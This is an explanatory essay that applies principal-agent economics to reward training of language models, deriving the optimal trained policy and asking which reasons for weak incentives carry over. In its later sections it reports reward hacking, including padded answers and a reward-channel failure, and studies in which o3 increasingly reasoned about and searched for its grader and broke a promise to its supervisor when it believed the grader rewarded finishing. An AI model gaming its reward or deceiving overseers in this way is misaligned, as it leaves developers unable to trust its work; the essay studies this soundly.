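# Which reasons for weak incentives apply to AI systems trained by gradient descent

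## Why employers often use weak incentives

Principal–agent theory is the part of economics that deals with delegated work. A principal wants something done and an agent does it, but the principal cannot fully observe the agent's actions. Examples include an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a company's board and its chief executive. Much of the theory concerns the strength, or power, of incentives, which is how strongly measured performance changes what the agent gets.

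Companies that train AI systems face a similar choice when they score a model's outputs and decide how much the scores should change its behaviour. Economists know several good reasons for keeping incentives weak, but they worked them out for human workers. Each reason depends on assumptions about the agent that may or may not hold for a model trained by gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters in many small steps).

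### The puzzle of muted incentives

In the simplest version of the theory, the worker has a single task, and some performance pay is nearly always better than none. A worker who earns nothing extra for extra output has little reason to go beyond a base level, so a small commission raises output at little cost. The best commission would be zero only if the worker were infinitely averse to risk or the measure of output were pure noise.

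Most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, called this a puzzle for incentive theory and gave examples of similar work done under different incentives. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, in effect earning a commission of 90% or more. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit, though the restaurants were otherwise very similar. A newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a flat wage. Commercial construction contracts often reward the builder for finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts seldom do, although delays are common and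 miserable for the owner.

In the last case, the clause can't be too hard to write, since other builders routinely sign it. Fear of risk alone could explain a gap between 90% and nothing only if a restaurant manager feared risk far more than a franchisee does.

### The linear contract

In the standard model, the principal offers a contract, which the agent accepts or declines. The agent then chooses a level of effort that the principal cannot see. Finally, the principal pays the agent according to a measure of performance, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The measure is x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is everything the agent does not control, including measurement error.

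A linear contract pays αx + β, where x is measured performance, β is the fixed wage, and α is the commission rate, the extra pay per unit of x.

Suppose a factory pays a worker $80 a day plus $2 for each shirt she sews. A shirt brings the factory $5 after materials. She can make 30 shirts a day without minding the effort, but each shirt after that is more tiring than the last. She would need 10 cents to make up for the effort of the first extra shirt, 20 cents for the second, and so on. She stops after 20 extra shirts, because she would need $2.10 for the next one and it pays only $2. She has then sewn 50 shirts and earned $180. Subtracting $21 for the effort leaves her $159 better off, and the factory keeps $70.

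If the factory raises the rate to the full $5 a shirt and charges her $90 a day for her place at the machine instead of paying a fixed wage, she increases her output to 80 shirts. After the fee and $127.50 worth of effort, she is $182.50 better off and the factory has its $90, so both have gained. On these numbers, the factory should sell the worker her own job, much as a fast-food chain sells a franchise, which is why employers' use of weak incentives is puzzling.

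The factory could not get the same result by ordering a worker to make 80 shirts, because managers can see how many shirts the worker makes but not how hard they work. If the worker makes only 60, the reason might be low effort or a bad batch of cloth.

A factory may also be unable to charge a fee like the $90. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) follow a common convention that rules out negative payments to the agent, which would include such a fee. Under that rule, a factory would earn nothing if it paid the full rate, so it would set a lower rate to keep a share. This reason for weaker pay concerns how two parties divide money and has little to do with how a measure affects work.

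Real contracts can also be nonlinear, such as those that pay a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström explains in his lecture that a salesperson who is far short of the target near the end of the month may hold sales back to get a head start on next month's, and so may one who has already reached it. Under a linear contract, an additional sale earns the salesperson the same amount whenever it comes, so they gain nothing by shifting it. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a linear contract is the best one under certain conditions, including that the agent can watch results accumulate and adjust.

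### High-powered and low-powered incentives

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) uses the terms "high-powered" and "low-powered" incentives in a chapter on why one large firm does not end up doing everything. Williamson calls incentives high-powered when the agent is a residual claimant, which means the agent keeps the net revenue that his or her own efforts affect. The worker who rents her place at the machine is a residual claimant. Williamson's example of a low-powered incentive is cost-plus contracting, in which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the supplier gains little by keeping costs down.

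Williamson considered a firm that buys a supplier and lets the former owner stay on as manager and keep the division's net revenue. Because the manager no longer owns the equipment, they can gain by running the machines hard and leaving the maintenance to a successor. The parent firm is also tempted to shrink the revenue it promised, which it can do through the internal prices and accounting rules it sets. Williamson expected such firms to use salaries and periodic monitoring instead, which have drawbacks too but give both sides less to fear.

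In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the strength of an incentive varies by degree with the commission rate, α. An employee with α = 0 has the weakest possible incentive, and an independent contractor with a large α has a strong one.

### Four reasons to keep pay weakly tied to performance

The first reason is that workers dislike risk. If bad cloth means a worker makes ten fewer shirts, she loses $20 when she is paid $2 a shirt and $50 when she is paid $5. She will want a higher average income to accept the larger risk, and this extra pay, called the risk premium, comes out of what she and her employer have to share.

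Noise in the measure makes the worker's pay riskier, so the more the count depends on cloth, breakdowns and miscounting, the lower the best commission rate. In the one-task model, this holds only because the worker dislikes risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would ignore errors that average out to zero.

Multitask distortion is a different problem. If the factory pays per shirt, the worker may sew worse seams or neglect the machine, because the shirt count doesn't reflect seam quality or maintenance. When an employer cannot measure the work that suffers, its best protection may be to weaken the reward for the work it can measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage.

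Lastly, good measurement is expensive. The factory could hire an inspector to check every seam, and Holmström and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully. But when checking costs more than it saves, the employer has to rely on a poor measure, and it is unwise to tie much pay to one.

Evidence from real firms does not easily distinguish these reasons. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied how electronics companies sold their components in the 1980s. Some used independent representatives, paid by commission, and others used their own employees, paid fixed wages. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. That fits the argument from noise. It also fits the argument from several tasks, if salespeople are supposed to build goodwill that sales figures don't capture, and it would fit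 if accurate sales records were simply expensive to keep. Holmström and Milgrom offer two separate explanations for the finding. The difference may not matter much to a firm choosing how to pay its sales staff, since all of these reasons support weak incentives. It matters a good deal when the agent is not a person, because some of the reasons may no longer apply while others still do.

### How reward training works

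A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the program draws one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that in this setting the model is the policy, which is a probability distribution over what to write, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base policy is the model's policy before reward training, learned mostly by predicting large amounts of existing text.

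Reward training changes these probabilities by repeating three steps. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes it, the training program samples answers from the model, scores each one, and updates the model to favour the answers that scored higher. Suppose the question is 17 times 24, and the model gets it right about one time in five. Out of ten sampled answers, two are 408 and score 1, and the other eight score 0. The program calculates how to change each of the model's parameters to make the two correct answers more likely, then moves all the parameters slightly in that direction. The model might then be right 22% of the time instead of 20%, and these small changes add up over many thousands of questions.

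The update is θ ← θ + ηĝ, where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size, and ĝ is an estimate, made from the sampled answers and their scores, of the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. This is gradient descent with the sign reversed to move towards a higher score.

For arithmetic, a short program that reads the final answer may be enough to score it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists such parsers alongside other models that act as verifiers. For qualities like helpfulness, developers often collect human judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to imitate them. The reward model then replaces the environment as the source of scores while the main model trains, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes.

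The update works the same way whether or not the score is a good one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* studies training with random rewards, where the procedure stays the same but the score no longer indicates which answers are correct. The old worry about piece rates therefore applies here too. A developer gets more of whatever the score favours, which may not be quite what the developer wants. When a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted, this is usually called reward hacking.

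### Testing each reason by its premise

Researchers have been applying parts of agency theory to AI for some years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract. It also applies the multitask warning that improving performance on the measurable task alone may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, were generally more cautious about applying economic models to AI. They found the models brittle, meaning that small changes in the assumptions can change the conclusions. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people can make this complaint about any theory in any field. Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that the models typically assume enforceable contracts and agents who work for pay. They thought the missing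 wage would probably make little difference, because another resource could replace it, such as computing time that an AI system could use for its own purposes. That substitution may work for a system that holds and spends resources, but it is less convincing for training, where the score is used to change the model rather than given to it.

Hanson is right that this is no reason to reject the theory, but Carlier and Davidson are right that its results don't automatically apply to AI systems. The sensible course is to identify the premise about the agent that each reason for weak incentives requires, and check whether a model in training satisfies it.

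The argument from risk aversion assumes an agent that would give up some average pay for more certainty and can refuse the job if the premium for bearing risk is too small. In the one-task model, the argument from noise also depends on the agent's dislike of risk, though errors in a score might harm training in some other way.

The multitask argument requires the rewarded activity and the neglected one to compete, so that more of one tends to mean less of the other. It does not require risk aversion, as Holmström and Milgrom say themselves. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) rebuilt the argument for AI systems from premises that involve little psychology: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the system has limited resources to divide. The model need not want anything,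 so long as it behaves as if it were maximising some weighted mix of these qualities. The proof assumes that the qualities of a model's answers compete for a fixed budget, as a worker's tasks compete for hours, but whether they really do depends on how models work.

Of the reasons for weak incentives, costly measurement requires the fewest assumptions about the agent, only that its behaviour depends on what the principal measures. The rest of the argument concerns the principal's budget, and a developer who pays people to judge a model's answers also has a budget.

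## What corresponds to pay and incentive strength in model training

A worker on the linear contract αx + β weighs the extra pay from more effort against what the effort costs her. If c(e) is the cost of effort e, she chooses the e that makes αe + β − c(e) as large as possible. Developers often write the aim of reward training in much the same way. They look for the policy π with the highest value of

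E[R] − (1/k) KL(π‖π₀)

Here R is the score of an answer, E[R] is the average score of the answers that π gives, and π₀ is the base policy. The last term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the policies are the same, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that π₀ rarely gives.

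Multiplying the objective by k gives kE[R] − KL(π‖π₀), which has the same best policy and looks more like the worker's problem. The score corresponds to measured performance, the distance from the base policy to effort cost, and k to the commission rate. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call k the reward strength in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They also keep the order of moves in a contract, with the developer choosing a reward first and the model then responding optimally.

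### The contract and the training run, item by item

| In the contract | In reward training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance, x | Score of an answer, R | Close match |
| Commission rate, α | Reward strength, k | The developer has several ways to change it |
| Commission earned, αx | kR | No money changes hands |
| Cost of effort, c(e) | KL divergence from the base policy | The developer chooses its weight |
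| Fixed wage, β | A constant added to every score | The constant has no effect |
| Outside option | None | |
| Right to refuse | None | |

A fixed wage helps persuade a worker to take the job and settles how she and her employer divide the gains. A constant added to every score does neither. The policy gets the constant whatever it answers, so adding it doesn't favour one answer over another.

The worker also has an outside option, the best she could do elsewhere, and she refuses any contract that leaves her worse off than that. A model in training has no outside option, and the program updates it whatever the scores are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield touched on this when they compared reward functions to incomplete contracts. Some explanations of why contracts have gaps depend on bargaining, for example when one side keeps quiet about a problem it has foreseen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield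 thought these explanations applied less obviously to reward functions, because designers don't bargain with machines over them.

Raising k also costs the developer no money, whereas a factory that raises its rate from $2 to $5 pays $3 more for every shirt. An employer who can't charge workers a fee may keep the commission low to retain a share of the revenue, but this reason for weak incentives doesn't apply to a developer.

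The match between effort cost and the KL penalty is the weakest. The seamstress's tiredness is a real loss, and a good contract takes it into account. The KL penalty is a setting that developers use to preserve the base model's competence and fluency, as Wang and colleagues explain. Moving away from the base policy harms nobody unless the answers get worse, so a developer has to choose k by its effect on the answers.

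### The ideal trained policy

Suppose the developer could set the probability of every possible answer freely. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best policy. Raising π(y) a little increases the average score at the rate R(y) and increases the penalty at the rate (1/k)(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). The probabilities must add up to one, so more of one answer means less of another. At the best policy, the difference between the two rates must be the same for every answer, or the developer could gain by moving some probability across. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + kR(y) + a constant, and therefore

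π_k(y) = π₀(y) e^(kR(y)) / Z(k)

where Z(k) is the sum of π₀(y) e^(kR(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

The trained policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(kR). If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^k. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, for a user who values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With k = 1, training raises the neutral reply's probability from 10% to 23%. Tripling the gap between the scores, or keeping the scores and setting k = 3, would raise it to 69%.

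Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and finds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and exp(kR) as the evidence. An answer with zero prior probability stays at zero, however high its score.

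### How quality changes as reward strength rises

Let V(y) be any quality of an answer that the developer cares about, such as whether it is true. Its average under the trained policy is N(k)/Z(k), where N(k) is the sum of π₀(y) V(y) e^(kR(y)). Differentiating N with respect to k brings down a factor of R inside the sum, and the same happens to Z. The quotient rule then gives

d/dk E_k[V] = E_k[VR] − E_k[V] E_k[R] = Cov_k(V, R)

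The subscript k means the averages are over answers from the current policy, π_k. As k rises, the average of V changes at a rate equal to the covariance between V and the score. So quality improves on average as long as the current policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be its better ones.

If V is the score itself, the covariance is the score's variance, which is never negative. A larger k therefore never lowers the average score, but it can lower the average of other qualities.

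Suppose people ask a model how to reset a router, and it gives three kinds of answer. Brief answers leave out a necessary step, complete answers include it, and padded answers include it among so many details that readers give up. The scoring program counts details, so it gives brief answers 0 points, complete answers 1 and padded answers 2. Let V be 1 if the reader gets the router working, which happens only with a complete answer, and 0 otherwise.

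| k | Brief | Complete | Padded | Average score | Cov(V, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 1.39 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.77 | 4% | 32% | 64% | 1.6 | −0.19 |

At first the reward mostly turns brief answers into complete ones. By k = 1.39, padded answers are as common as brief ones and the covariance has fallen to zero. The best k is the one at which the covariance falls from positive to zero, which here is 1.39. Doubling it raises the average score from 1.0 to 1.6 but undoes the whole improvement for readers.

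Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, arrived at the same condition for a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method draws several answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The best strength, meaning how strongly the odds favor higher scores, is where the covariance between the score and true quality is zero. If higher scores always go with lower quality, the best strength is zero, which means ignoring the score.

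They also state that average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. That fits cases like the router, where quality first rises with the score and then falls. The claim can fail when quality changes direction more than once as the score rises. If answers scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 are bad, good, bad and good, a policy that moves up through the scores can improve, get worse and improve again. A zero covariance may then mark a low point, or only one of several peaks.

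For small k, the KL divergence behaves much like the worker's effort cost. The average score rises by about k times the variance of scores under the base policy, while *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) approximates the KL divergence as half of k² times that variance. Halving a small k therefore halves the gain in score and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. Likewise, halving the seamstress's commission halves her extra shirts and cuts her effort cost to about a quarter. The variance of the scores corresponds to how readily she responds to pay. If every answer from the base policy earns the same score, no value of k will change the policy.

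In principle, a developer could estimate the best k before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for the whole change in V between the base policy and π_k, which is Cov₀(V, e^(kR)) / Z(k). The formula uses only answers from the base policy, so the developer could sample some, judge their quality and estimate the change. But when k is large, the estimate depends heavily on rare answers with very high scores, which a small sample can miss. In the router example, padded answers make up 4% of the base policy's output, and a sample of twenty would contain none of them about 44% of the time.

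Carlier and Davidson had a related doubt about using agency models for AI. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which can hide the danger of an action nobody foresaw. The covariance identity doesn't assume this, but a developer using it to choose k still needs to know about the answers that matter.

### Why the size of the reward is a poor gauge

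A worker who earns $5 a shirt has a stronger incentive than one who earns $2. In many training runs, however, a reward of 100 for each correct answer has exactly the same effect on a model as a reward of 1.

One reason is that k and R appear only as a product in the formula for π_k. Multiplying every score by 100 and dividing k by 100 leaves the policy unchanged, so the size of the reward matters only relative to the size of the penalty.

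The other reason is normalisation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model gets 17 times 24 right in two of ten attempts and the reward for a correct answer is 1, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer counts as +2 and each wrong one as −0.5. With a reward of 100, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 40, so the answers still count as +2 and −0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the normalised scores depend only on which answer scored higher.

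*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Yu Wang, an independent researcher, trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The models received a reward for finishing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus could be the main difference between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation made that small difference count as much as a difference in task success.

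Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. After normalisation the signals reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and the final success rate was 1% or less in all three runs. The models predicted their surroundings very well but had stopped completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus. The coefficient cancels only while the bonus accounts for most of the spread within a group. If there is another reward of similar size, the coefficient matters again, just as the relative pay for two tasks matters to a worker.

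Not every method normalises in this way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular methods and finds that they differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so larger rewards produce larger updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that skipping the division gave better and more varied answers when the scores came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

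Incentive strength depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of training steps. In the simplest idealised case, each step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(ηR), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After T steps the policy is exactly π_k with k = ηT, so training for twice as long doubles k even if the reward stays the same. A KL penalty limits this growth, because beyond some point a further gain in score no longer makes up for the extra distance from the starting policy.

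Normalisation also makes the strength of the incentive vary between questions in the same run. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. If the run also has a KL penalty, dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of s has the same effect as replacing k with k/s. For a question that the model gets right half the time, s is 0.5 and the strength is 2k. For a question it gets right 1% of the time, s is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10k, as if an employer paid a higher commission on jobs that almost always fail than on jobs that succeed half the time.

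### How real training departs from the ideal

No developer can calculate π_k for a real language model. The sum Z(k) runs over every possible answer, and the number of answers grows exponentially with their length, so even sampling one token from the exact policy is infeasible, as Khalaf and colleagues explain. Practical methods optimise approximations of the ideal objective instead. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) quantifies the resulting loss. Any other policy π scores lower than π_k on the objective E[R] − (1/k) KL(π‖π₀), by exactly KL(π‖π_k)/k.

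Sampling also limits real training. The formula for π_k raises the probability of every high-scoring answer, however rare, but a real training run learns only from the answers it samples. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably never be scored. Real training may therefore miss some good answers, and some ways of cheating, that the ideal policy would find.

Perhaps the most important difference is that answers share parameters. In the ideal case the developer changes each probability separately, so training on arithmetic doesn't affect answers about routers. In a neural network, an update that makes the answer 408 more likely also changes parameters that the model uses for everything else. For a small step of ordinary gradient ascent, the change in average V is the step size times the inner product of the gradients of average V and average R. This change can be positive or negative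 even for a quality that the scored answers don't involve. The covariance identity is a good guide to changes among answers to the same question, but it can't predict these spillovers.

### The objection that reward is not pay

A commission changes what a worker does because she knows about it and wants the money. When a model answers 408, the training program doesn't give it anything. The program only uses the score to calculate an update. On this view, reward shapes a model roughly as breeding shapes a dog, and there is no reason to expect the model to care about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits Turner with the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

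Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered a version of this objection. Human workers have their own interests, they wrote, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer and would seem to need no incentive to behave well. They replied that the designer's stated reward function usually differs from what people want, because designers can't think of every circumstance and some things are too costly or difficult to write down. Contracts often have gaps for the same reasons. They called such errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Once the reward function differs from what people want, they argued, the system and its designer pursue different ends, and agency theory applies.

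This assumes that the system pursues its stated reward, which is the point in dispute. A better reply is that the theory requires only that behaviour changes *as if* the model were maximising kE[R] minus a cost. The seamstress stops when another shirt no longer seems worth it, and the economist's formula predicts roughly where that will be, even though she doesn't solve any equations. Likewise, the derivation of the covariance identity doesn't refer to what the model wants or expects.

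Models with quite different motives could earn high scores in the same training. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists some motives that researchers have proposed, including a desire for reward itself, a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that models that behave the same way in training may act very differently once people use them. The "as if" reply is therefore strong for behaviour during training but weak for behaviour afterwards.

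Recent evidence also suggests that some models take their graders into account. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines part of the reward training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. Over that period, the model's written reasoning on alignment tests went from mentioning that it might be in such a test in 2% of cases to doing so in 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about rewards and oversight in general, and more often searched its environment for a grader.

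However, a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. In the online discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptic objects that any capable model will consider where its input came from, and that a grader is one plausible source. Thinking about graders doesn't show that a model is trying to please them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves found tests in which reasoning about graders increased while the rate of bad behaviour ended close to its starting level.

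Højmark and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to break a promise to its supervisor or leave the work unfinished. For a checkpoint from late in o3's reward training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

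The two copies differed only in their documents, so beliefs about the grader and the leaders must have caused the gap. Because the documents swapped both preferences at once, the gap shows that the grader influenced the model more than the leaders did, but not how much the grader would matter alone. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, it is strong evidence that reward can leave models with something like an interest in their grader. At least in these checkpoints, and on tasks like these, continued training on rewards made the model more responsive to what it thought would earn them.

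### Which reasons need an agent that anticipates reward

The argument from risk aversion requires an agent that anticipates its reward, since a worker has to foresee that her pay may vary before she can ask for extra pay to compensate. The argument may not apply even to a model that thinks about its grader. The late o3 checkpoint acted on beliefs about what the grader would reward, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would accept a lower average reward in exchange for a steadier one.

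The one-task argument from noise depends on the same dislike of risk, so it also requires anticipation. Any other harm from noisy scores comes through the updates they cause, whether or not the model anticipates them.

Multitask distortion doesn't require foresight. In the router example, padded answers spread because they score well, and the covariance turns negative without the model anticipating anything. Anticipation could make the distortion worse, though, because a model that has learned to infer what the grader checks can do so on tasks that weren't in its training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. Swapping the grader's preferences changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

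Anticipation can also help a principal by filling gaps in an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for carrying boxes across a room and doesn't mention the vase in her way. She walks around it because she expects to be blamed or billed if she breaks it, or because she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason. A language model may still avoid the vase, since it learned its base policy from text by people who mostly avoid breaking vases, but a large enough k can override that habit if breaking vases gets the boxes across faster.

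When a model's work takes a lot of time or money to measure, the developer can score less of it, whatever the model expects. Expectations matter more when checks are occasional. A worker who knows that an inspector looks at one seam in twenty may sew every seam carefully, because she can't tell which one will be checked. Checks affect a model that doesn't anticipate them only through the training updates that follow.

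## Risk aversion and the sharing of risk

Economists have worked out the argument from risk more precisely than the other reasons for weak incentives. It leads to a formula for the best commission rate, and the derivation shows what the argument assumes about the worker and the employer.

### Deriving the best commission rate

Measured performance is again x = e + ε, where luck, ε, now has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Holmström and Milgrom give the agent the utility function u(w) = −e^(−rw), where w is pay minus the cost of effort and r is the coefficient of risk aversion. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and this decline is faster when r is larger.

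The certainty equivalent of an uncertain sum is the sure sum that the agent likes equally well. If pay w is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(−rw) is e^(−rm + r²v/2). A sure sum of m − ½rv gives the same utility. The agent therefore values uncertain pay at its mean minus ½rv, where ½rv is the risk premium.

Under the contract αx + β, average pay is αe + β and its variance is α²σ². The agent's certainty equivalent is

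CE = αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

Effort doesn't affect the last term, so the agent works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it pays, which means c′(e) = α.

The principal then sets the fixed wage, β, just high enough to match the agent's outside option, U. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, average profit is e − αe − β. Substituting the value of β that makes CE equal to U gives

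profit = e − c(e) − ½rα²σ² − U

Only the agent dislikes risk, but the risk premium reduces the principal's profit. As Holmström explains, the principal ultimately bears the agent's burden from both risk and effort.

Now suppose the principal raises α slightly. Effort rises at the rate 1/c″, where c″ is the curvature of the effort cost, and each extra unit of effort is worth 1 − c′(e), or 1 − α. The risk premium rises at the rate rασ². At the best commission rate the gain and the loss are equal, so (1 − α)/c″ = rασ², and therefore

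α* = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

With r = 2, σ² = 1 and an effort cost of ½e², which makes c″ = 1, the best rate is 1/3. In the table below, the surplus the two sides share is the value of the effort minus its cost and the risk premium.

| α | Effort | Effort cost | Risk premium, r = 2 | Surplus, r = 2 | Surplus, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
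| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Raising the commission rate from 1/3 to 1 triples effort but multiplies the risk premium by nine. With r = 2, a rate of 1 leaves the two sides together worse off than if they had no contract. With r = 0, there is no risk premium, and the best rate is 1.

The seamstress from the earlier example would have to be extremely risk-averse for her best rate to fall far below the value of a shirt. Her shirts are worth $5 each, so her best rate is $5/(1 + rσ²c″). Each extra shirt costs her ten cents more effort than the last, so c″ = 0.1. Suppose luck moves her daily count by a standard deviation σ of ten shirts. If her risk aversion r is 0.01 per dollar, she would accept a sure $38 in place of a coin flip for $100. That is fairly cautious, but her best rate is still $4.55. To bring the rate down to $2, r would have to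 be 0.15, and she would then accept less than $5 in place of the coin flip.

### How well risk explains human contracts

The formula predicts lower commissions where the measure is noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies that had tested this prediction. Of the eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm another person's land for a share of the crop, found that they kept a larger share where returns were more uncertain. Of the five studies of franchising, three found that it was more common in riskier settings and two found no relationship.

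Prendergast's explanation, which assumes risk-neutral agents, is that uncertainty also affects who makes the decisions. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its project manager there what to do, check that the work gets done, and pay a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, where the company knows little, it lets the manager decide and ties pay to the project's profit. The value of this freedom grows with uncertainty. If two activities have independent, normally distributed returns with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, the better one beats that mean by about 0.56σ on average.

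Farming in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh fits this account. Tobacco yields there were much less certain than rice yields, but tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop. Tobacco farmers could respond to changing prices by planting more or less tobacco, whereas land suitable for rice was usually unsuitable for other crops.

Such findings have other explanations. Prendergast cites Ackerberg and Botticini's argument that farmers who mind risk less may choose riskier crops. Riskier crops could then go with stronger incentives even if every farmer disliked risk. Prendergast also finds that the positive relationship can reverse when uncertainty makes a measure easier to manipulate. A surgeon paid according to mortality rates could probably avoid difficult patients more easily in experimental surgery than in routine appendectomies.

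Laboratory experiments can remove some of these complications. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that principals cut performance pay and raised fixed pay when output was noisier, as the theory predicts. But agents produced substantially more when output was noisier, despite the weaker incentives. *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) puts the cut in the piece rate at only 8.1%. It also cites a similar experiment in which the rate fell by 12.7% when the theory predicted a fall of one third, and another in which riskier output didn't lead agents to ask for lower piece rates.

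Corgnet and colleagues used an even simpler setting for their own experiment. Participants stated the lowest fixed pay they would accept at different commission rates, and "effort" was a sum of money instead of real work. The trade-off between risk and incentives appeared clearly, even among participants who liked risk. This last result doesn't fit the standard theory, but it fits one in which people also distort probabilities.

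The premium seems modest for chief executives too. *How Large Is the Pay Premium From Executive Incentive Compensation?* (Albuquerque, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2024) used the terms of actual US contracts to simulate how much each executive's pay could vary. A one-standard-deviation increase in this variability was associated with extra pay worth 13.5% of total pay. The implied risk aversion was well below what earlier studies had assumed, and Albuquerque and colleagues call the premium economically small. Some of the premium may not reflect risk aversion, since a risk-neutral executive whose pay can't fall below a floor would also earn more on average when pay is more variable.

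People dislike risky pay, and employers respond to that, but the effect looks too small to explain why most employees earn no commission. So if the argument from risk fails for AI systems, the general case for weak incentives loses less support than the argument's prominence in economic theory would suggest.

### What the argument assumes

Risk aversion is a reason for weak incentives only if the agent gets diminishing utility from pay. If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the risk premium is zero and the optimal incentive strength α* is 1, however large the noise variance σ² is.

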